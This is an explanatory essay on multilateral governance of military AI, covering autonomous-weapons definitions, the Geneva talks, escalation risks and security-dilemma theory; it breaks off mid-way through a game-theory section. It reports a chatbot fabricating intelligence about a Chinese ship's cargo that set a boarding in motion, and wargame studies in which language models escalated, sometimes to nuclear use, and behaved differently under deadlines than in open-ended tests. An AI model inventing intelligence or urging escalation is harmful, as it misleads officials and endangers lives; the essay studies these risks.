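# Multilateral governance of military AI: how rival great powers could agree limits on autonomous weapons

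## What counts as military AI, and what would it mean to govern it?

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence in the systems and operations of armed forces. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, lists examples including autonomous weapons, decision-support software, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Governing military AI means limiting such uses, whether through one government's orders to its own forces or a treaty with inspectors.

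No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The most advanced talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) two more years to work on autonomous weapons and, as Anews reported, left open whether the result will be legally binding.

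### Autonomous weapons, decision support and nuclear command

Public debate often treats three uses of AI as one: weapons that find their own targets, software that proposes targets to people, and AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Sensors measure such things as heat, shape, movement or radar emissions. The system compares these readings with a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The user therefore does not choose the particular object the weapon hits, and probably does not know when or where the strike will come.

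This definition does not require AI. A landmine fits it, and so do the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The ICRC notes elsewhere that air-defence systems can also be autonomous weapons, though they generally run on simple rules. Conversely, a missile may use AI to navigate, or to stay locked on a target that a person has picked, without being an autonomous weapon. A rule on autonomous weapons would cover some machines that contain no AI and leave out a great deal of military AI. The two subjects still belong together because the ICRC reports that armed forces are putting increasingly complex AI into autonomous weapons, which makes the effects harder to predict.

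Diplomats in Geneva use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The December 2025 draft of the experts' working document, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", the description also covers systems used only to destroy objects. The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that whether this version covers a system depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers mainly meant it for.

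An AI decision-support system is software that recommends targets, assessments or courses of action to a human who formally decides. Such systems process large amounts of data to produce analyses, recommendations and predictions (Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, 2025). Armed forces already use them in decisions about force, as *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* documents from war-zone reports. Opinions on their value differ, even within the Red Cross's own publications. The ICRC told the United Nations that well-designed tools, properly used, may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm, but *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, treats their failings as permanent and warns that reliance on them could make civilian suffering worse.

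Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack and authorise or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. AI could be used to sort satellite and radar data for signs of a launch, estimate what an adversary is about to do, or draw up options for a leader. Most of these uses are technically decision support, but they need a category of their own because an error could be so serious and there would be so little time to catch it. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so leaders would have minutes to judge whether a warning was real. The ICRC lists autonomous weapons, decision support and cyber operations as the applications that worry it most, and does not single out nuclear command.

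### One drone in three settings

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, offers a useful way to distinguish a weapon that a person controls from one that a person merely launches. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he breaks the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information about the possible target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether a thing of that type is a lawful target, and confirming that the thing about to be struck is of that type. He calls the last task individuation. A person can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, he points out, without knowing whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van.

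Suppose an army sends up an armed drone to look for enemy vehicles. If the drone is remotely controlled, a pilot watches the video, finds a vehicle, identifies it and fires. A person carries out all four tasks at the time of the strike, even if the camera is poor or the pilot makes a mistake.

If software scans the video, marks one vehicle as a probable enemy tank and asks the operator for approval, the drone is still not an autonomous weapon, because nothing happens until a person agrees. But the software now gathers the information and makes the first classification, and the operator may see little beyond what it displays. How much control the operator keeps depends on whether they have other sources, have time to check them, and ever turn a recommendation down. Labels such as "autonomous" don't capture these factors. The ICRC lists over-reliance on the output among the dangers of decision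 support. An operator who approves a target every few seconds meets the formal requirement for human approval but may contribute almost nothing to the decision.

With full autonomy after launch, the operator sets the type of target, the search area and the level of confidence required for a match, and the drone selects the individual target. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target, works in roughly this way. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets and build the library, but the Harpy selects which radar to attack. Real systems often fall between human approval and full autonomy, because an operator watches and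 can call off an attack. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use are supervised in this way, with mines the main exception.

Human control is the requirement that people understand and direct a use of force and can stop it, though states still dispute how a treaty should word this. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the September 2026 report affirms that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with international law. With autonomous weapons, people exercise most of that control before launch, by limiting the target, area and time, and it weakens during the flight. Ireland's delegate said in the debates of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that the longer a system operates in space and time, the more the operator's original assessment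 of the targets degrades.

A hard case arises when a crew identifies a particular enemy column and sends a drone to attack vehicles within it. The chair's recorded understanding is that this drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because the crew itself determined the group, while a drone sent to attack any tank it can find falls inside. Bangladesh wanted the text to refer to "a group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each target within the group. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. The word order matters because a broad reading of "group" would exempt many weapons from any rules that follow.

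### What the law already requires, and who answers

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, old or new. The principle of distinction requires fighters to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The principle of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The law also protects fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering, and it bans weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective.

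Machines have no duties under international humanitarian law, and the governmental experts wrote in their December 2025 draft that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to them. Commanders and soldiers answer for the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out. A state answers for the wrongful acts of its forces, as the experts had already agreed in 2022, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Individual guilt can be hard to prove because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a weapon hits a school through an error that nobody foresaw, the state may owe reparation while no individual is guilty of a crime.

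Lawyers disagree about when the user of an autonomous weapon must judge whether its strikes are lawful. The ICRC holds that every strike is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike, across the whole area and period of operation, would be lawful. This is feasible only under strict limits, and the ICRC thinks weapons aimed at people could hardly ever meet the requirement. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to aim it.

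Sari objects that when a weapon is activated, there is no specific target yet to verify. If the law required humans to make every legal determination, and they could do so only before launch, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC itself does not conclude. He would let the machine do part of the verification, provided that its operator can anticipate how it will do so and account for it afterwards.

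His logical point is hard to refute, but his account also shows how little it would permit in practice. He concedes that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to exceed what current systems can do. Referring each decision to a person would defeat the purpose of the weapon, and programming it to break off whenever civilians or their property are at risk would make it much less useful. The two positions nearly agree on targets that are military by nature, such as a hostile radar, but they disagree about people and about buildings that become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them.

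### Forms of governance, from weakest to strongest

Since humanitarian law already applies, governing military AI means supplementing it with clearer rules, wider commitments or better ways to identify violators. The forms of governance below are ordered roughly from least to most legal force.

| Form | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy: a government's rules for its own forces | Its own officials and soldiers | Internal discipline; other states have no legal claim, and the government can rewrite the policy |
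| Confidence-building measure: a voluntary step such as a hotline or advance notice of a test | Usually nobody in law | Loss of trust; the other side may stop cooperating |
| Political declaration: a public commitment by governments | Those that endorse it, politically but not legally | Criticism and embarrassment |
| General Assembly resolution: a text that UN members vote on | No state, where it makes recommendations | No penalty |
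| Binding protocol: an agreement attached to the CCW that covers one class of weapon | States that consent to that protocol | Legal responsibility to stop and make reparation; the CCW has no inspectors |
| Stand-alone treaty: a separate agreement with its own rules | States that join it | The same legal responsibility, plus any procedure that the treaty provides |
| Inspecting agency: a treaty with a permanent body to check compliance | States that join, which must also admit inspectors | Inspectors report findings; members can suspend a state's rights or turn to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto sanctions |

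The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 is an example of unilateral policy. Sari (2026) cites it alongside the ICRC's and the experts' definitions. The directive governs the behaviour of a leading military power without requiring other states' consent, but the United States can change or withdraw it on its own. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), affirms that international law, including human rights law, applies to these weapons. The resolution reflects the views of many governments but is not binding on them.

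A treaty's legal force is also a poor guide to its effect when the states that matter stay out. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is binding on its members, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing inspectorate, but its members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, years after the chemical attacks that investigators attributed to the Syrian air force.

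The content of a text and its legal form are separate choices. The Geneva experts wrote "elements of an instrument" without prejudging the type of instrument, and the same sentences could end up in a declaration or a protocol. Turkey joined the consensus in September 2026 while recording that the work should not serve as a step towards a binding agreement. It added that "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has, a reading that lets a state accept strong wording without accepting new duties.

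### What survival risk means

Survival risk is the risk of harm on the scale of nuclear war or worse, which could kill a large part of humanity or end civilisation. Unlawful killing on a battlefield is a different kind of harm, but campaigners sometimes describe both in the same terms. Before the November 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability, and a Human Rights Watch official spoke of "existential dangers". These harms are serious reasons for new rules, but none of them alone threatens human survival. The link to survival risk is escalation, in which a limited clash grows into a larger war. The ICRC (2026) names escalation among its concerns, alongside harm to civilians.

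Obeying the law of armed conflict does not remove that danger. An autonomous drone that strikes only enemy radars, far from any civilian, may comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. But if a nuclear power relies on those radars to warn it of incoming missiles, its government could mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear attack.

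## How could military AI endanger human survival?

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects ballistic missiles. Russia's nuclear doctrine at the time listed attacks that could disrupt its nuclear response among the grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use them. A conventional war can therefore damage systems that nuclear forces rely on without necessarily leading to nuclear use.

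Military AI could contribute to a catastrophe in four main ways. Automated forces could fight each other before commanders can intervene. A false AI assessment could mislead a government during a nuclear crisis. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could make a state fear losing its nuclear weapons unless it uses them early. And cheap autonomous weapons could spread until armies or armed groups can use them for mass killing.

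### Automated forces that react to each other

Suppose two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with drones and ship defences that can fire without human approval. Each has tested its own software but never seen the other's. A drone turns sharply to avoid a collision, a ship's defences classify the turn as an attack run and shoot it down, and the remaining drones fire back because their rules permit it. Within a minute or two, several ships are burning. Commanders learn of the fight after it has started, and to each of them the enemy appears to have fired first. Their governments must then decide whether to strike the airfields and command posts that could launch the next attack, and some of those command posts may also serve nuclear forces.

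No known battle has begun this way. The nearest evidence comes from two incidents in finance and air defence, neither of which came close to starting a war. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while automated trading programs bought from and sold to one another. A five-second automatic halt in a Chicago futures market helped to stop the fall, but rival armed forces have no shared mechanism like it. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery, under time pressure, mistook a returning British Tornado for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew.

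Armed forces have a motive to remove the pauses that would let people step in. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, told the American public broadcaster VOA that China's military wants to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Liao also said there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could trigger or escalate a war. Accounts of how a clash at sea could lead to a nuclear launch rest mostly on inference.

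Clashes between machines may make it easier for governments to avoid escalation. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The danger of escalation is greater where automated weapons operate alongside crewed ships or near the bases and radars that nuclear forces depend on, and where one exchange of fire can trigger another without anyone deciding that it should.

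### A false picture in a nuclear crisis

An AI system that sorts warning data could report a missile launch that never happened, and a language model, the software behind chatbots, could invent a detail in an intelligence summary. Officials expect the worst during a crisis, so they are more likely to believe such errors. A false assessment may also reach the leader without the doubts a human analyst would have attached. If the leader then raises the alert level, the rival may see missiles and bombers being made ready and do the same, and each side's preparations would seem to confirm the original error.

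Forged videos and images could add to the confusion. Brookings, a Washington research institute, described how false footage flooded social media during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, including huge explosions in Tel Aviv and satellite images purporting to show damage to the American military. A government with its own satellites can check such pictures, but one with poor intelligence or an angry public may act on them before checking.

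False alarms predate AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. Warning officers can also compare satellite data with ground radar, which works on a different physical principle. That comparison could expose an AI error in either one. Intelligence about a rival's intentions cannot be checked against an equivalent independent source, so AI errors may be more dangerous in the reports that shape leaders' expectations before any alarm sounds.

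According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, AI could distort leaders' decisions even if neither the United States nor China hands control of nuclear weapons to machines. AI tools that suggest courses of action may tilt leaders towards the more escalatory ones, and fabricated intelligence may distort their view of a threat. Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear use do not cover the information and advice those humans receive.

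### The Chinese ship in the Middle East

The most discussed case of such an error comes from the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring. The intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

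Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells the CNN story and sets out the sequence of errors. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's manifest. An analyst examined it with a chatbot, which combined secret signals intelligence with open sources and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which the officers who received it treated as regular intelligence. Four people told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it while military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce the report and called the operation off.

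CNN had several sources for the preparations, but all of them spoke anonymously. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered CNN's request for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The most widely quoted claim, that the report "almost started a war", is one source's opinion. War on the Rocks later repeated it as fact, but subsequent articles that draw on CNN's reporting add no independent confirmation.

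Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since written a letter calling for investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government departments. Gulf News, which covered the letter in *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, noted that the material the senators released did not independently establish the failure.

A false report written with AI probably did set an operation in motion, though it seems nobody outside the government can judge how close it came to a fight. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a grave provocation, but war would have required further decisions in Beijing and Washington. A similar incident happened without AI in 1993, when American officials accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks until an inspection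 in a Saudi port found none.

AI may speed up intelligence mistakes and give them a convincing format. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, another retelling, in The Indian Express, cites a source who describes similar inventions elsewhere in the intelligence community, and officials who worry that pressure to produce and share information quickly leaves analysts less time to check it. Officials and analysts also told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how agencies use AI. The second use of the chatbot may have mattered most, because it produced a summary in the usual format, which no longer looked like a chatbot's guess.

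### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises for several years. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among fictional nations. Most models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. In two studies from 2026, researchers used newer models and asked more detailed questions.

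In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. He ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and the 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew that this was an accident.

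Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare in the games but did occur. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and the models sometimes reduced the level of violence but never chose to concede or withdraw. Deadlines greatly changed which models won. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended scenarios but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline brought defeat close. A safety test without a deadline could therefore pass a model that behaves very differently under the time pressure of a real crisis.

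*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

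The eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 per cent of answers (ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) and 23 per cent (GLM, from the Chinese developer Zhipu). Almost all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

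For military use, the more important result is that the answers often changed. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, even though the runs differed just in the order of the options. Some of this variation comes from the test settings, which leave some randomness in each answer. But Jensen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. Two allies could put the same question to the same system in their own languages and get different advice.

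These studies do not measure how likely a real government is to escalate. Payne's models played the leaders themselves, whereas a real leader hears from ministers, officers and diplomats and has a country to lose. His games all ended with a winner, 86 per cent of them by knockout, while real crises often end in a settlement that both sides can present as success. Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so their models could not ask for more intelligence or propose a private deal. They repeated a sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option because a fixed list can leave out answers that a model would otherwise give. Their design also cannot show whether the models were wrong to recommend different actions for different countries, since sound advice for North Korea might well differ from sound advice for France. An armed force could also use a different model, with different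 instructions, for a narrower job.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that an officer who uses one of these models for decision support and asks it a question only once cannot tell whether it would give the same answer again.

### Fear of losing the deterrent

Nuclear deterrence depends on the expectation that a country could still retaliate after a surprise attack. States protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines at sea or on launchers that move by road or rail. A government that is sure some of its missiles would survive can wait before responding to a doubtful warning.

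AI could weaken a state's confidence that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, by picking a submarine's faint sound out of ocean noise or by searching satellite images for launchers faster than human analysts can. A state that believes its rival can do this has several dangerous options. It can keep more missiles ready to fire, allow lower-ranking commanders to launch them, or plan to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land. In a severe crisis, it may consider striking first, before its weapons are destroyed. Its rival, seeing those preparations, has a stronger reason to attack early as well. This can happen even if the tracking system doesn't work, because fear of it can be enough to make a state take these steps.

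Evidence for such a capability is thin. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Chinese firm had published details of the American build-up before the war with Iran, including the passage of two aircraft-carrier groups and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The firm, which is certified to supply China's armed forces but is not part of them, boasted that it had "exposed" how the carrier groups refuelled. That is the firm's own claim about its product. More importantly, carriers and parked aircraft are large objects in the open, whereas submarines are hidden by seawater, which blocks radar and lets light through for only a short distance, so navies still hunt them mainly by sound.

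Mobile missiles have also been hard to find. In 1991 coalition aircrews flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, but investigators later could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Sensors have improved enormously since, but an attacker trying to escape retaliation would have to find nearly every launcher and submarine at about the same time and track them until its weapons arrived. The defender can build decoys, move its launchers more often or add submarines. One American ballistic-missile submarine carries about 20 missiles with several warheads each, so missing a single boat would be disastrous for the attacker.

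A reliable disarming strike against any large nuclear power therefore looks unlikely. The fear of one is harder to dismiss, because no government can inspect a rival's tracking software, and a navy that learned to follow submarines would keep it secret. States with smaller arsenals, with few submarines or launchers, have the most reason to worry. China's 2021 position paper on military AI, cited in War on the Rocks, warned of damage to the global strategic balance.

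### Cheap weapons in large numbers

A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot and a radio or cable link, which limits how many an attacker can use at once. Software that finds its own targets would remove the need for either, so a group with enough money could launch thousands of small drones. Once stolen or leaked, the software would cost almost nothing to copy. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned in November 2026 that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible (Inter Press Service, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

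The same article describes autonomous weapons as already spreading through the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa, but its examples are drone attacks in general. It quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, crediting drones with most of a year's casualties in Ukraine. An official told the *New York Times* that a single drone attack in Sudan's civil war had killed more than 150 people. These figures show how lethal cheap drones have become, but not whether a person or a program chose the targets.

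In Ukraine, pilots control most small attack drones. Because jamming cuts the radio link, both sides have added software that keeps a drone on a target its pilot has picked, but this software alone does not make the drone an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian military intelligence says a Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets itself, but this claim comes from one side in the war. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, thinks the AI in Russian drones could pass to Iran, which is adding AI to its own drones. Published accounts of strikes in Sudan focus on casualties and rarely explain how a drone found its target. In the Middle East, the clearest example of an autonomous weapon is still the radar-hunting Harpy, which long predates modern AI. Autonomous attack is therefore real, but it is much less documented than drone warfare as a whole.

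The step from there to a threat to human survival is the weakest of the four. A small drone usually kills one person or a few, so killing 100,000 would take tens of thousands of successful strikes. Ukraine builds millions of drones a year, so a state could make enough. Getting them to their victims is harder, because small drones have short ranges, carry little explosive and work poorly in bad weather or against walls and nets. An armed group would also need launch sites and people to prepare the weapons without being noticed. Such an attack could be one of the worst massacres in history and still leave nearly all of humanity alive.

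The greater risk is that cheap weapons could draw nuclear powers into war. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid more than a hundred small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and struck bombers from its nuclear forces. Ukraine said each drone had its own pilot, and Russia had no doubt who was responsible. If an unknown group launched a similar attack with autonomous drones during a crisis between two nuclear powers, the victim might blame its rival. With no pilots or radio links to trace, investigators would have fewer clues, and the government might act before they finished.

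### Could AI make war more precise, or crises clearer?

Supporters of military AI argue that it can reduce these dangers. A system that compares many sources could detect that a supposed military building is now a clinic, or that a warning signal matches sunlight on clouds, which caused a false alarm from Soviet satellites in 1983. Both uses are plausible, but their benefit depends on the quality of the data and on how armed forces use the time saved.

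The Iran campaign is the largest recent test of AI decision support. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for them. By this account, Maven supported decisions, but people still ordered the attacks. On the campaign's first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The *New York Times*, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible.

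AI's role in that strike is less certain. The three senators who asked about the Chinese ship also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data at Minab, but they offered no independent proof of either claim. In a letter covered by FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia put the number of children killed at 123. They listed the strike as an example of AI misuse, but elsewhere in the letter they raised faulty chatbot advice only as a possible cause. If the reports about old data are right, more accurate aim would not have saved the school, because the system's information about the site was out of date.

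To test the claim of greater precision, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths per strike with and without AI support, over similar targets. Armed forces hold most of the data. Researchers would also need to count the strikes, because software that halves the civilian harm of each attack but lets an army carry out three times as many would increase total civilian harm.

More accurate targeting can spare a family living beside an ammunition store, but the ability to find and hit small moving objects also makes a rival's missile launchers easier to destroy. Using AI to understand a crisis better has fewer drawbacks, provided that officials use the time it saves them to check its output. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials checked it only after the aircraft had taken off, according to CNN's sources.

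## Why do rivals who fear the same disaster still race?

As War on the Rocks points out, neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to stumble into a war that AI set off, yet both keep putting AI into their armed forces. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", and President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Theorists of international relations have long argued that two governments can both understand a danger, both prefer to stop, and still have good reasons to carry on, so recklessness may be only part of the explanation.

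### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. A group that cannot count on anyone else for protection arms itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure why, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe. Herz thought the nuclear standoff of his day was only the most extreme form of a problem as old as human society.

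Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) uses the rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, but no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this view half correct, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable Germany already was to them.

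Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume their rivals know it too, so if a rival arms in response, they take that as proof of hostility. Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one as well. It compared the results if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built and if both did, and favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

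Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees the same habit in relations over AI. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that Washington and Beijing both worry about losing control of military systems, but that these shared worries have rarely led to practical cooperation because each side asks whether a proposal would help the other. She says Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating. If so, an American offer to disclose information as a first step could look to Beijing like a demand to take a risk before trust exists. Xiao blames Washington more than a neutral observer might, but her account of the mutual suspicion does not depend on that.

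### Attack, defence and software

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, the first of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when destroying an enemy's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own, which gives states reason to arm heavily and strike early. When defence has the advantage, new forces add more to their owner's safety than they take from the rival's, so the rival can restore its own safety with a smaller increase and the build-up dies down. Beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. In 1914 European leaders expected a quick victory for whoever moved first, and trenches and machine guns proved them wrong only after the war had begun.

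The other variable is whether rivals can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A state that relies on fortresses can protect itself without frightening its neighbours, because fortresses cannot be used to invade. Most weapons are more ambiguous. Egypt, for example, used anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. Together, the two variables give four situations.

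| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell offensive from defensive forces | Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and gain by striking early. Europe before 1914 came close to this. | States still alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe at once. Jervis thinks most of history resembles this. |
| Rivals can tell them apart | Conquest is possible, but a build-up of offensive weapons gives warning. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by doing so. |

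Military AI mostly belongs in the upper row. It is dual-use, meaning the same techniques serve civilian and military purposes. A program that recognises tanks in drone footage is also as useful for stopping an invasion as for planning one. Software is invisible from outside, and Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth note in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that a "smart" missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one. The hardware can still offer some clues. A fixed gun that shoots down drones over an air base threatens nobody's territory, while a long-range attack drone does, whatever software they run.

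It is unclear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Drones that watch a front line day and night help the defender by making it hard for an army to mass for an attack. A sudden strike by thousands of autonomous drones would help the attacker, and Jervis observes that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A cautious military planner will probably prepare for the worse case, and the rival's planner will see those preparations.

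Submarine hunting shows how hard it is for a state to limit itself to defensive capabilities. Jervis regarded missile-carrying submarines as defensive because they could retaliate against cities but were of little use for destroying each other. A state could therefore reassure its rival by giving up the means of hunting them. But it would still want to research these methods to learn whether its own submarines were safe, and it might need to hunt other submarines that threatened its shipping. Jervis also expected that a government sure of its own good intentions would assume its rival had nothing to fear from its hunting programme. The same reasoning applies to AI that tracks submarines or mobile missiles.

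Later writers have questioned parts of this theory. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They agree that a strong defensive advantage is best, because deterring an attack then takes few arms. But in their model welfare falls as attack becomes easier and then rises again, so a moderate offensive advantage can be worse than a large one. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic about a world in which defence dominates. Peaceful and aggressive states alike will buy defensive weapons there, so a peaceful state has to make large concessions to prove its motives. He concludes that states can do so safely only if neither attack nor defence has the edge and offensive and defensive forces are distinct, a distinction that software blurs.

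### A game with two states

In a simple game, two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race by fielding military AI as fast as possible or to show restraint by holding back systems they have not properly tested. The payoffs below are hypothetical and only show how a choice depends on the ranking and spacing of the outcomes.

| Outcome for one state | Game 1: racing alone pays best | Game 2: accidents cut that gain | Game 3: shared restraint is worth more |
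|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In game 1, racing is always better. It gives a state 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust does not help when the game is played once, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

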